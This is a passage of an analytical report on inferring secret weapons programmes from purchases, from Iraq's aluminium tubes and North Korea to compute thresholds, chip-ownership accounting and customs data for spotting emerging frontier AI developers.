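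A CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency rejected the suggestion in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Meanwhile, the Army centre's opinion had made CIA analysts more confident, but this apparent second expert view was partly a result of nobody having checked.

The number of tubes also led analysts to opposite conclusions. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003) reported that the CIA took it as a sign of a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Department of Energy calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, but was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country with a secret weapons programme had ever run that many centrifuges. A larger order is stronger evidence of a weapons programme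 only if the programme would plausibly need that many tubes.

Other details that seemed suspicious were ordinary. Analysts thought a price of up to $17.50 a tube was high enough to indicate a priority purchase, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise tube. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the Army centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story". Analysts who reasoned this way could hardly have counted anything Iraq said or did as evidence against the centrifuge theory.

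The rocket explanation also had weak points. Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than its earlier rockets had needed, yet just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear. The head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands, and engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets tightened the specifications, hoping that would help. This seems plausible, and it means that goods can look too good for their stated purpose because the person ordering them is afraid of being blamed.

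The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines. These were dual-use goods too, and the sources who reported the magnet purchases had linked them to missiles.

### North Korea

In late 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. In April 2003 European authorities stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes that a German trader had sold, supposedly for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. American officials inferred that North Korea was building an enrichment plant in addition to its known plutonium programme.

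The rival explanations were that the tubes had an ordinary use, or that North Korea had bought centrifuge equipment without getting a plant to work. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* (2010) that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo was among those who considered the American assessment dubious. Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s, but some experts pointed out that centrifuges alone could not prove a developed programme.

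In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues a new hall at the Yongbyon nuclear site that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The visit confirmed that a programme existed but did not reveal how far it had got by 2002. The North Koreans said they had started building the hall only in 2009. Installing that many centrifuges so quickly suggests years of practice elsewhere, which would make the early warnings at least partly right.

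American analysts do not seem to have had much better evidence on North Korea than on Iraq. The WMD Commission acknowledged this in 2005, according to the Arms Control Association. The main difference is that North Korea, besides its purchases, had a known supplier of centrifuges, since Khan confessed to selling the technology there. In Iraq, agencies inferred the whole programme from goods that had other uses.

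### Scoring the estimates

Several researchers have tried to score analysts' estimates beyond the few that became notorious. Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, used government archives and declassification requests to compare how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates, which would make the aluminium tubes a rare exception.

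Bollfrass also found that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. If the ten-to-one ratio holds for the British and Americans alone, about one in 100 of their estimates was too high. Unless the sample is very large, the ratio depends on a handful of overestimates, and reclassifying a few of them would change it a lot.

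Montgomery-Amo came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He looked at American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covers 16 states, has the same result and attributes it mainly to the influence of policy on intelligence. (The WMD Commission looked for political pressure on the Iraq estimates and found none.)

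Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counts. Analysts who assess a country correctly twenty times and exaggerate badly once score 95% if the researcher counts estimates, but the same record may be classed as a failure if the researcher counts countries. Scores can also change as facts come out. North Korea was one of Montgomery-Amo's nine overestimates, and Hecker saw the centrifuges later that year.

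The clearest numbers are on how well analysts judged countries' intentions. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries were seeking or would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the assessments he could test were correct. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

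| Period | Wrong when analysts predicted a weapons effort | Wrong when they predicted none |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 32 | 4 of 11 |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 51 | 13 of 105 |

More than half of the alarms in the 1950s were false. By the 1960s only about one in six was false, and misses had become the more common error, which fits Bollfrass's finding for later decades. Analysts' confidence also became more justified. Of the predictions they treated as certain, 6 of 14 came true in the 1950s and 29 of 31 in the 1960s. Miller concludes that analysts had learned from their early failures. The history of Iraq suggests that they can also overreact to a single failure, because being surprised by Iraq's nuclear program in 1991 made them more willing to believe claims about Iraqi centrifuges in 2002.

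These figures don't isolate the error rate of purchasing signals, because analysts also had satellite images, informants and diplomatic reports. Bollfrass found that assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, although one would expect international supply chains to be easier to follow. He doesn't fully explain this. Two possible reasons are that imports let a programme grow in jumps, and that analysts can learn very little from a shipment of parts about whether the buyer can make them work. Estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter.

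### Searching millions of trade records

Computers now let researchers look for patterns in far more transactions than officials could read in the 1970s. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin and Bukharin, 2020), a report for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, applied this approach to Pakistan and India.

For Pakistan, the researchers began with 55 organisations that American or Japanese authorities had listed. In more than four million shipping records, they found 955 foreign companies that had supplied at least one of the 55. They kept the 33 that had supplied two or more, then looked at who else in Pakistan was buying from them. By comparing products, addresses and corporate connections, they identified 46 more companies with a high risk of buying for the nuclear programme, none of which was on a national control list.

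India has hardly any listed buyers to start from, so the researchers used more than 40,000 public tenders, in which nuclear facilities invite companies to bid for work. They found 222 companies that had contracts with at least one of seven facilities outside IAEA safeguards, and 86 of these had worked for two or more. This is more direct evidence than the Pakistani records because a tender names the facility seeking the goods. Supplying such a facility can be legal for an Indian contractor, so these contracts aren't evidence of a crime.

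The 46 Pakistani companies are best understood as leads. Customs descriptions are too vague to distinguish a controlled valve from an ordinary one, and export licences are not public, so the researchers could rarely tell whether a transaction was illegal. They did not know how many of the 46 were false positives. These records also omit smuggled goods, and requiring a supplier to have at least two known customers excludes any that serves only one.

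More importantly, both searches started from known programmes. Margolin warns that an unknown programme would probably be much harder to detect. Iraq's EMIS purchases, for example, were hard to detect because there was no list of known buyers to start from and the goods came from many companies that also had plenty of ordinary customers.

### Centrifuges that need no imports

Purchasing signals reveal little about a country that can make what it needs. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state can now build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He cites the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. He adds that a hidden centrifuge programme is extremely difficult to detect, and concludes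 that governments should address why states want nuclear weapons instead of relying on technology controls.

Albright's earlier study of actual purchases, by contrast, found that few states seeking nuclear weapons had managed alone. The managers of Iraq's centrifuge programme, which ran alongside EMIS, realised early that they could not make modern components accurately enough, so they set out to get parts for 50 centrifuges from European companies, along with the machines to produce more. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* likewise identifies outside assistance as a major factor in the spread of nuclear weapons over the long term.

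These findings don't refute Kemp, because a country may buy abroad to save time. Iraq also wanted a modern Western design, whereas his claim concerns a much simpler one. But surely more states could in principle build a centrifuge than could organise the work. Kemp partly accepts this in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), where he said that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own institutions. Montgomery-Amo goes further and argues that foreign help is often counterproductive, noting that Libya and Iraq had a lot of it and failed.

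Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, welcomed Kemp's article but doubted that it would resolve a question that had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. Kemp's argument matters for detection even if it is not entirely right. Iraq built most of its EMIS power supplies itself, but most of the subcomponents came from abroad and were neither expensive nor hard to get. By building the power supplies at home, Iraq replaced a few conspicuous purchases with many unremarkable ones. The absence of suspicious imports is therefore weak evidence that a country has no programme.

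### From centrifuge parts to AI chips

Kemp's objection applies much less to AI chips. Workshops in many countries can make centrifuge parts, but TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A new laboratory can't build its own frontier accelerators. Some buyers can use Chinese-made chips instead, but those also come from a small number of firms. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists this concentrated supply chain and the demand for power, networking and cooling among the features that make large AI training runs promising to monitor.

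Innocent buyers are a much bigger problem for analysts tracking AI developers than they were for nuclear analysts. Few organisations outside the nuclear field had reason to order maraging steel rotors by the thousand, but many order accelerators in such quantities. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspecting the goods also helps less. An analyst could measure an aluminium tube and compare it with a rocket casing, but the chips used to train a frontier model may be identical to those used to answer customers' questions. Analysts need to know how the owner connects and uses the chips, which outsiders can seldom see.

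Analysts could therefore easily make the same mistake with chips that they made with the tubes. If a cloud company buys 20,000 accelerators every year anyway, its orders are informative only to the extent that they differ from that pattern.

A developer who knows that analysts count new chips can rent old ones instead, which would resemble Iraq's choice of EMIS. An analyst who watches only the newest accelerators would miss such an effort, much as export officials missed the soft iron.

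Analysts tracking AI developers also have far less time to recover from a mistake. Governments were slow to understand Pakistan's inverter enquiry but still had years to respond, whereas a developer may have a frontier model within months of acquiring the chips.

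## Deciding how much hardware signals a frontier effort

An analyst deciding which chip buyers to investigate needs a starting threshold. Laws and forecasts measure training in arithmetic operations, but sales records list numbers of chips, so the analyst first has to convert between the two.

### From chips to operations

The computation in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

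Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200.

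Those inputs are only reasonable middle values. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts utilisation between 20% and 60% and starts from a training run of about 100 days, based on models such as GPT-4. It treats nine months as the longest run that makes economic sense. Chips are also getting faster, and if the speed of the leading chip has risen 1.4-fold a year since mid-2023, as Epoch AI projected, one chip from late 2026 does the work of about three H100s.

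| Change to the example | Chips for 10²⁶ | Chips for 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| None (H100, 40%, 90 days) | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 20% utilisation | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| 60% utilisation | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| Nine-month run | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Chips three times as fast | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Nine-month run on chips three times as fast | 3,600 | 360 |

The same order for 11,000 chips could thus support runs of very different sizes. An analyst can account for differences between chip models by converting every purchase into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power. The analyst still has to guess how long the owner will run the chips and how well.

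An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, but a developer who switches to 8-bit training doesn't necessarily need half as many chips, because utilisation may be lower. Epoch AI could not tell whether its starting estimate described 16-bit training at 50% utilisation or 8-bit training at 25%, and both give the same total.

### Why no fixed number lasts

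Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation, for example by filtering their training data better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and with 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The number of H100s needed for a 90-day training run would fall from 32,000 to about 5,400 and then to about 900.

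The rate is uncertain. Earlier estimates that Epoch AI reviewed in 2025 ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher figure for developers who are catching up with a capability others have already reached. Most newcomers are catching up, so this matters a great deal if it is right. One commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, models whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to improve on, and the commenter suggested treating this separately from progress at the frontier. Sixfold seems the safer figure for planning.

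Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that such gains are already affecting frontier models. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it places no limit on the pace of its research.

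Meanwhile, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. An alarm level has to allow for both trends.

### The computation outside the final run

The arithmetic so far covers only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer tests designs and data on smaller models, abandons some attempts, and may use existing models to write training data. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

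Epoch AI put the cost of an H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000. A cluster of 32,000 would therefore cost $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion, and it could be used again after the run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, enough to buy that cluster at least six times. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but the final run is still a small part of what a leading laboratory needs.

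This makes hardware a better signal than the falling cost of a final run would suggest. But a developer may do the extra computation by running its chips for longer instead of using more of them. Suppose its experiments and failed attempts take three times as much computation as its final run of 10²⁶ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s would complete all of this in about a year, compared with three months for the final run alone. An analyst could tell these two cases apart from the length of a lease, but not from a purchase of that many chips.

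A newcomer can run fewer experiments by copying published methods, but it is less clear how long it could keep up that way. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, and lists compute for experiments among what developers need to find them. An organisation that only copies may produce one model that passes the frontier test and then fall behind.

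### Starting from somebody else's model

A developer can also skip most of the early computation by downloading an open-weight model, whose maker has published its trained parameters, and training it further. Pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of total training computation when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Adding a tenth to the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would require only about 130 H100s for 90 days, which is too few to be a sensible threshold for an alarm on chip purchases.

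Training after pretraining can improve a model a lot. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models with the same pretraining loss. These results came from laboratories with large reinforcement learning programmes, so they don't show that 130 chips would be enough. Epoch AI points out that the newer methods, which include distillation (training one model on another's output) and training models to reason, can also use significant compute.

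This route also complicates the test for a frontier developer. If the leading Chinese models are about eight months behind the frontier, as IFP estimates, anyone who downloads one with open weights has a model inside the one-year margin without doing any training. A fair test would compare the modified model with the original and count the organisation as a frontier developer only if its own training made a substantial difference. Light modifications will be hard to detect from hardware, but an organisation that trains the model heavily will need a cluster much like those other developers use.

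### How many organisations each threshold would cover

Epoch AI's projections from May 2025 show how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold grows. They include only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and count models that share a pretraining run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one.

| Threshold in operations | H100s for a 90-day run | Projected models, cumulative |
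|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | About 30 by the start of 2027; 80 by 2028; 235 by 2030 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | More than 100 by 2030 |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | First model in 2028 |

The middle scenario behind these figures assumes that investment keeps growing at its historical rate until 2030. By then, 61 models exceed 10²⁶ in the pessimistic scenario and 528 in the optimistic one.

Epoch AI left the number of developers for later research, so any conversion from models to organisations is rough. If each organisation had produced three of the models, the 30 at the start of 2027 would come from about ten organisations and the 235 in 2030 from nearly 80. Leading laboratories will probably produce more than three each by 2030, which would lower the 2030 count of organisations. On the same assumption of three models each, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models at 10²⁵ by the end of 2028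 would mean about 35 to 100 organisations.

Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to distrust the counts near 10²⁶. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, and if they made the same mistake with other models, fewer have crossed the threshold than the projections imply. But the projections also leave out models that developers never revealed.

Epoch AI projects that 11 models will meet the moving threshold of a tenth of the largest run in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. At three models per organisation, 11 models would come from about four developers.

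Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half, so identifying frontier developers from chip purchases alone will produce false positives at any threshold.

### Where the law makes developers declare themselves

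Analysts would have less to infer if developers had to announce large training runs. The EU comes closest to requiring this. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice goes to a regulator, so analysts outside it may not see it at once, and the act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use.

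California's SB 53 is also in force and covers developers from the start of a qualifying run. But according to National Law Review's summary of the duties that apply to every frontier developer, they must publish a report when they deploy a new model or substantially modify one, which is too late to give any lead time. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to file its first recommendations on changing the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The governor has proposed independent testing at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing during training would reveal a developer earlier, but only if legislators adopt the proposal and the developer comes forward.

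New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold as California's, 10²⁶. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are better for getting information from known developers than for finding unknown ones.

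Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the forecasts are roughly right, he exaggerates, but he is right that the number of developers covered would grow. An analyst's threshold can be considerably lower than a legal one because crossing it only has to start an investigation, while legal duties burden every developer they cover.

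### Setting and revising an alarm level

An analyst can base the alarm level on the best models of a year ago, because a newcomer who can match them today meets the capability criterion for a frontier developer. The analyst estimates the computation used to train one of those models, divides it by a year's gain in efficiency, and converts the result into H100e.

For late 2026, the starting figure might be Vladimir Nesov's guess, in his reply to backslashN, that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. To match them, a newcomer would need about 4,200 H100e with a sixfold gain, or about 14,000 with a 1.8-fold gain. An analyst who would rather check too many buyers than miss one should use the lower figure, rounded to 4,000.

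The other criterion, a tenth of the largest known run, gives a much higher number. Nesov guesses that the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A tenth of that would need 48,000 H100s for 90 days. An organisation has to meet only one of the two criteria, so the lower number should be the threshold for an alert.

An alarm set at 4,000 H100e could miss a developer near the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describes both as near the frontier in 2025. Those totals correspond to only 1,300 and 1,600 H100s running for 90 days. The alarm would have missed an organisation with just enough chips for either final run, and would have caught only one that also had chips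 for experiments. A developer could also stretch a run to nine months and need a third as many chips. Buyers of between 1,300 and 4,000 H100e are therefore worth investigating if something else about them is suspicious, such as a group of new recruits from a frontier laboratory.

Someone enforcing a ban would set a far lower threshold. The same proposed agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and allow no more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, which leaves a wide margin for better algorithms. But a 16-chip limit would be useless for picking out emerging developers because it would flag a great many ordinary businesses and university departments. Smaller facilities are also harder to find by physical search, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only those of around 10,000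 H100e or more.

The analyst should add up all the hardware an organisation owns or rents, including small orders placed under different names if there is good reason to connect them. Otherwise a buyer could avoid being flagged by splitting an order for 6,000 chips into two orders of 3,000.

Revising the level twice a year is sensible, because it will double about every seven months if frontier runs grow as fast as the largest sites. An analyst who never raised it would get more and more false alarms, making the useful ones harder to find. Some news should prompt an immediate revision. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov had guessed 50,000 H100s for the Opus 4 models, so an analyst using his estimate should have halved the level on the day of the disclosure. After lowering the level, the analyst also has to recheck past purchases, because a buyer that fell below the old level may be above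 the new one and already have its chips running.

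## Tracing chip sales to their owners

An alarm level of a few thousand H100e is useful only if the analyst can find out who owns that many chips. Chip makers don't publish lists of their customers, so outside researchers start with total production, which they can estimate fairly well, and try to work out where the chips went. If an unidentified new developer owns its hardware, its chips are among those that researchers can't match to an owner.

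### Why production limits the world's stock

An AI accelerator combines processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the dies busy. Advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the newest dies. It also runs the main packaging process, CoWoS. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features on the dies.

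The scarcest of these components limits how many accelerators anyone can make. In 2025 the bottlenecks were packaging and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could have packaged about 645,000 wafers in 2025. If each wafer holds 15 large accelerators (the actual number depends on their size), the ceiling for the year would be about 9.7 million accelerators. A secret buyer of a million would have taken about a tenth of the world's supply.

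A hidden factory could in principle break this limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for frontier chips today because of the size and complexity required. Production figures therefore rule out very large secret stockpiles of these chips. They also give some warning of growth, because TSMC finishes the dies about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold. But they don't identify the final buyer.

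### From revenue to chips, and from chips to companies

Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI computing power, doesn't publish how many chips it sells, but as a listed company it must publish its revenue. It reported $107.6 billion from data centres for the quarter to October 2026. To estimate chip sales from such a figure, Epoch AI takes the 80–85% that comes from computing rather than networking equipment, subtracts a little for software and cloud services, and divides the rest by estimated chip prices.

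The next step is to divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia attributes 50% of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". This category seems to include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle but not Meta, which has no cloud business. Adding Meta raises the share of these five companies, known as hyperscalers, to about 60%.

To divide sales within this group, Epoch AI relies mostly on financial analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Epoch AI then compared such estimates with each company's capital spending. If Meta had kept an 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. This adjustment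 is sensible, but it amounts to about $4 billion, or roughly 100,000 chips, which is far more than a newcomer would need to train a frontier model.

Smaller companies can be easier to measure if they are publicly listed and AI chips are most of their business. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From the chips and power it had added that year, Epoch AI calculated that each GPU needed 1,472 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, so Epoch AI estimated which GPU models it was buying and calculated how many that capacity could power. This gave about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, at the end of 2025, including some awaiting installation. The GPUs in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported,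 which supports the estimate.

Nvidia's filings also disclose the share of revenue that comes from its largest customers. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that three direct customers brought in 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of Nvidia's fiscal year 2027. Nvidia did not name the customer that accounted for 16% of second-quarter sales. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build the chips into servers for somebody else, so a name might not identify the owner. American accounting rules require this disclosure only for customers that account for at least 10% of revenue. For Nvidia that is now more than $11 billion a quarter, so an emerging developer is unlikely to appear in the filings.

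Announcements name buyers, but the numbers in them can be unreliable. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but never confirmed that it had. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. At the usual price of under $50,000 each, including networking, the chips would have cost about $20 billion. The reported figure may have included other equipment or a later expansion. Analysts who tally such reports should separate plans from deliveries. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does this by sorting chips into deployed, installing and announced.

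### What remains unassigned

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips were traced to a company. Their figures come from Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, and the unit is almost certainly H100e, not chips. Epoch AI puts total sales at about 20 million H100e, and its separate estimates for the named owners add up to the same 15.7 million, as the first three rows below show. The difference between the units is large because one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

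| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% | Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | Its own filings |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | Capacity of its data centres |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 | 6% | Sales of models made for China, Huawei's output |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% | Subtraction |

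The traced chips, which provide 78% of the world's computing power, therefore all belong to seven well-known companies. In a search for an unknown developer, tracing them mostly rules out organisations that were never candidates.

Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of the remaining 17%. Smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, may own most of it. There are dozens of them, and Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger ones. Other owners include national laboratories, companies that want their own hardware for privacy or control, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. The 17% also includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds.

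Epoch AI's published split by owner ends in 2025, but later sales figures suggest that the share not assigned to a named owner has grown. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, gives revenue of $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Revenue from the second group rose 195% in a year, while total data-centre revenue rose 110%. These growth rates imply that the second group's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. Some of these customers, such as CoreWeave, are well known, but an unknown buyer would also be in this group.

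According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued and the unassigned share stayed the same, unassigned capacity would reach about 8.7 million H100e by the end of 2026.

### Looking for 30,000 chips

Suppose a newcomer had acquired 30,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. That is 0.15% of the world's stock and 0.9% of the unassigned part, which is large enough to include 112 buyers of this size. Under the rough projection for the end of 2026, that number would be 290.

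Subtraction can't reveal such a buyer. CoreWeave is one of the best-documented owners in the data, yet Epoch AI's 90% interval for its stock runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. That 55,000 range is nearly twice the newcomer's entire stock. The purchase wouldn't stand out in Nvidia's revenue either. Even if the newcomer had bought 30,000 latest-generation chips at $40,000 each, the $1.2 billion total would be about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter.

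The analyst can shrink the unassigned part by identifying more of its owners. Subtracting Tesla's 120,000 H100e leaves 3.24 million, and the analyst can also subtract the capacity that neoclouds publish. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the total can be traced this way, which would leave around a million H100e with no known owner. That could still include 33 newcomers with 30,000 each. However, chips smuggled into China may account for a large part of it, since Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100e.

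Top-down accounting is better for testing a rumour than for starting an investigation. At the end of 2025, an analyst could have dismissed a claim that somebody had secretly gathered three million H100e, because that buyer would have needed nearly all of the unassigned chips. A secret purchase of 30,000 would have fitted easily within the unassigned total. To find a buyer of that size, the analyst needs a lead from elsewhere, such as a seller, lender, landlord or former employee, and can then use the accounts to check whether the alleged purchase is possible.

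Estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips come out late. Researchers have to wait for the quarterly results and then for somebody to divide the sales among owners, and Epoch AI's latest breakdown shows ownership as it stood almost a year ago. The sales totals may still include chips that aren't running yet, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. Assembly and delivery to the final owner take more time, and installation can take weeks or months after that.

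### Why customs codes mislead

Most accelerators cross at least one border and so should appear in customs records, but no customs code is specific to AI servers. Nearly all countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, known as the Harmonized System, and many publish monthly totals for each code.

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by US Federal Reserve researchers de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), uses three product codes that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. One of them, for computer parts and accessories, includes gaming graphics cards. The researchers left out the general code for processor chips because it mixes AI chips with many others. Their choice of codes excludes a lot of unrelated electronics, but they warn that it may also omit some AI hardware.

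The result depends heavily on which codes a researcher includes. With these three, AI goods made up about 2% of world merchandise trade in 2025. The World Trade Organization used about 100 product lines, from raw silicon to finished servers, and got about 15% for the first half of the year. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to sort the more detailed ten-digit American codes, and finds that products for building and running AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025. That figure doesn't contradict the others, because it covers one country and a broad range of goods. None of these totals shows how many accelerators were traded.

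More detailed codes don't necessarily help. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, yet the imports recorded under it are far below what Nvidia's production suggests. De Soyres and colleagues think this is probably because most of the processors arrive inside servers or on larger boards, which have different codes. An analyst who searched for graphics processors by name would miss most of the trade.

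Two countries can also put the same shipment under different codes. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade between them under the three codes. American officials recorded most of it as processing units, while Taiwanese officials put more of it under the other two codes. Adding the three codes together removes most of this discrepancy. A larger mismatch may indicate smuggling, but an analyst has to rule out differences in classification first. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz suspects that smuggling explains a mismatch in the records of servers going from Malaysia to China.

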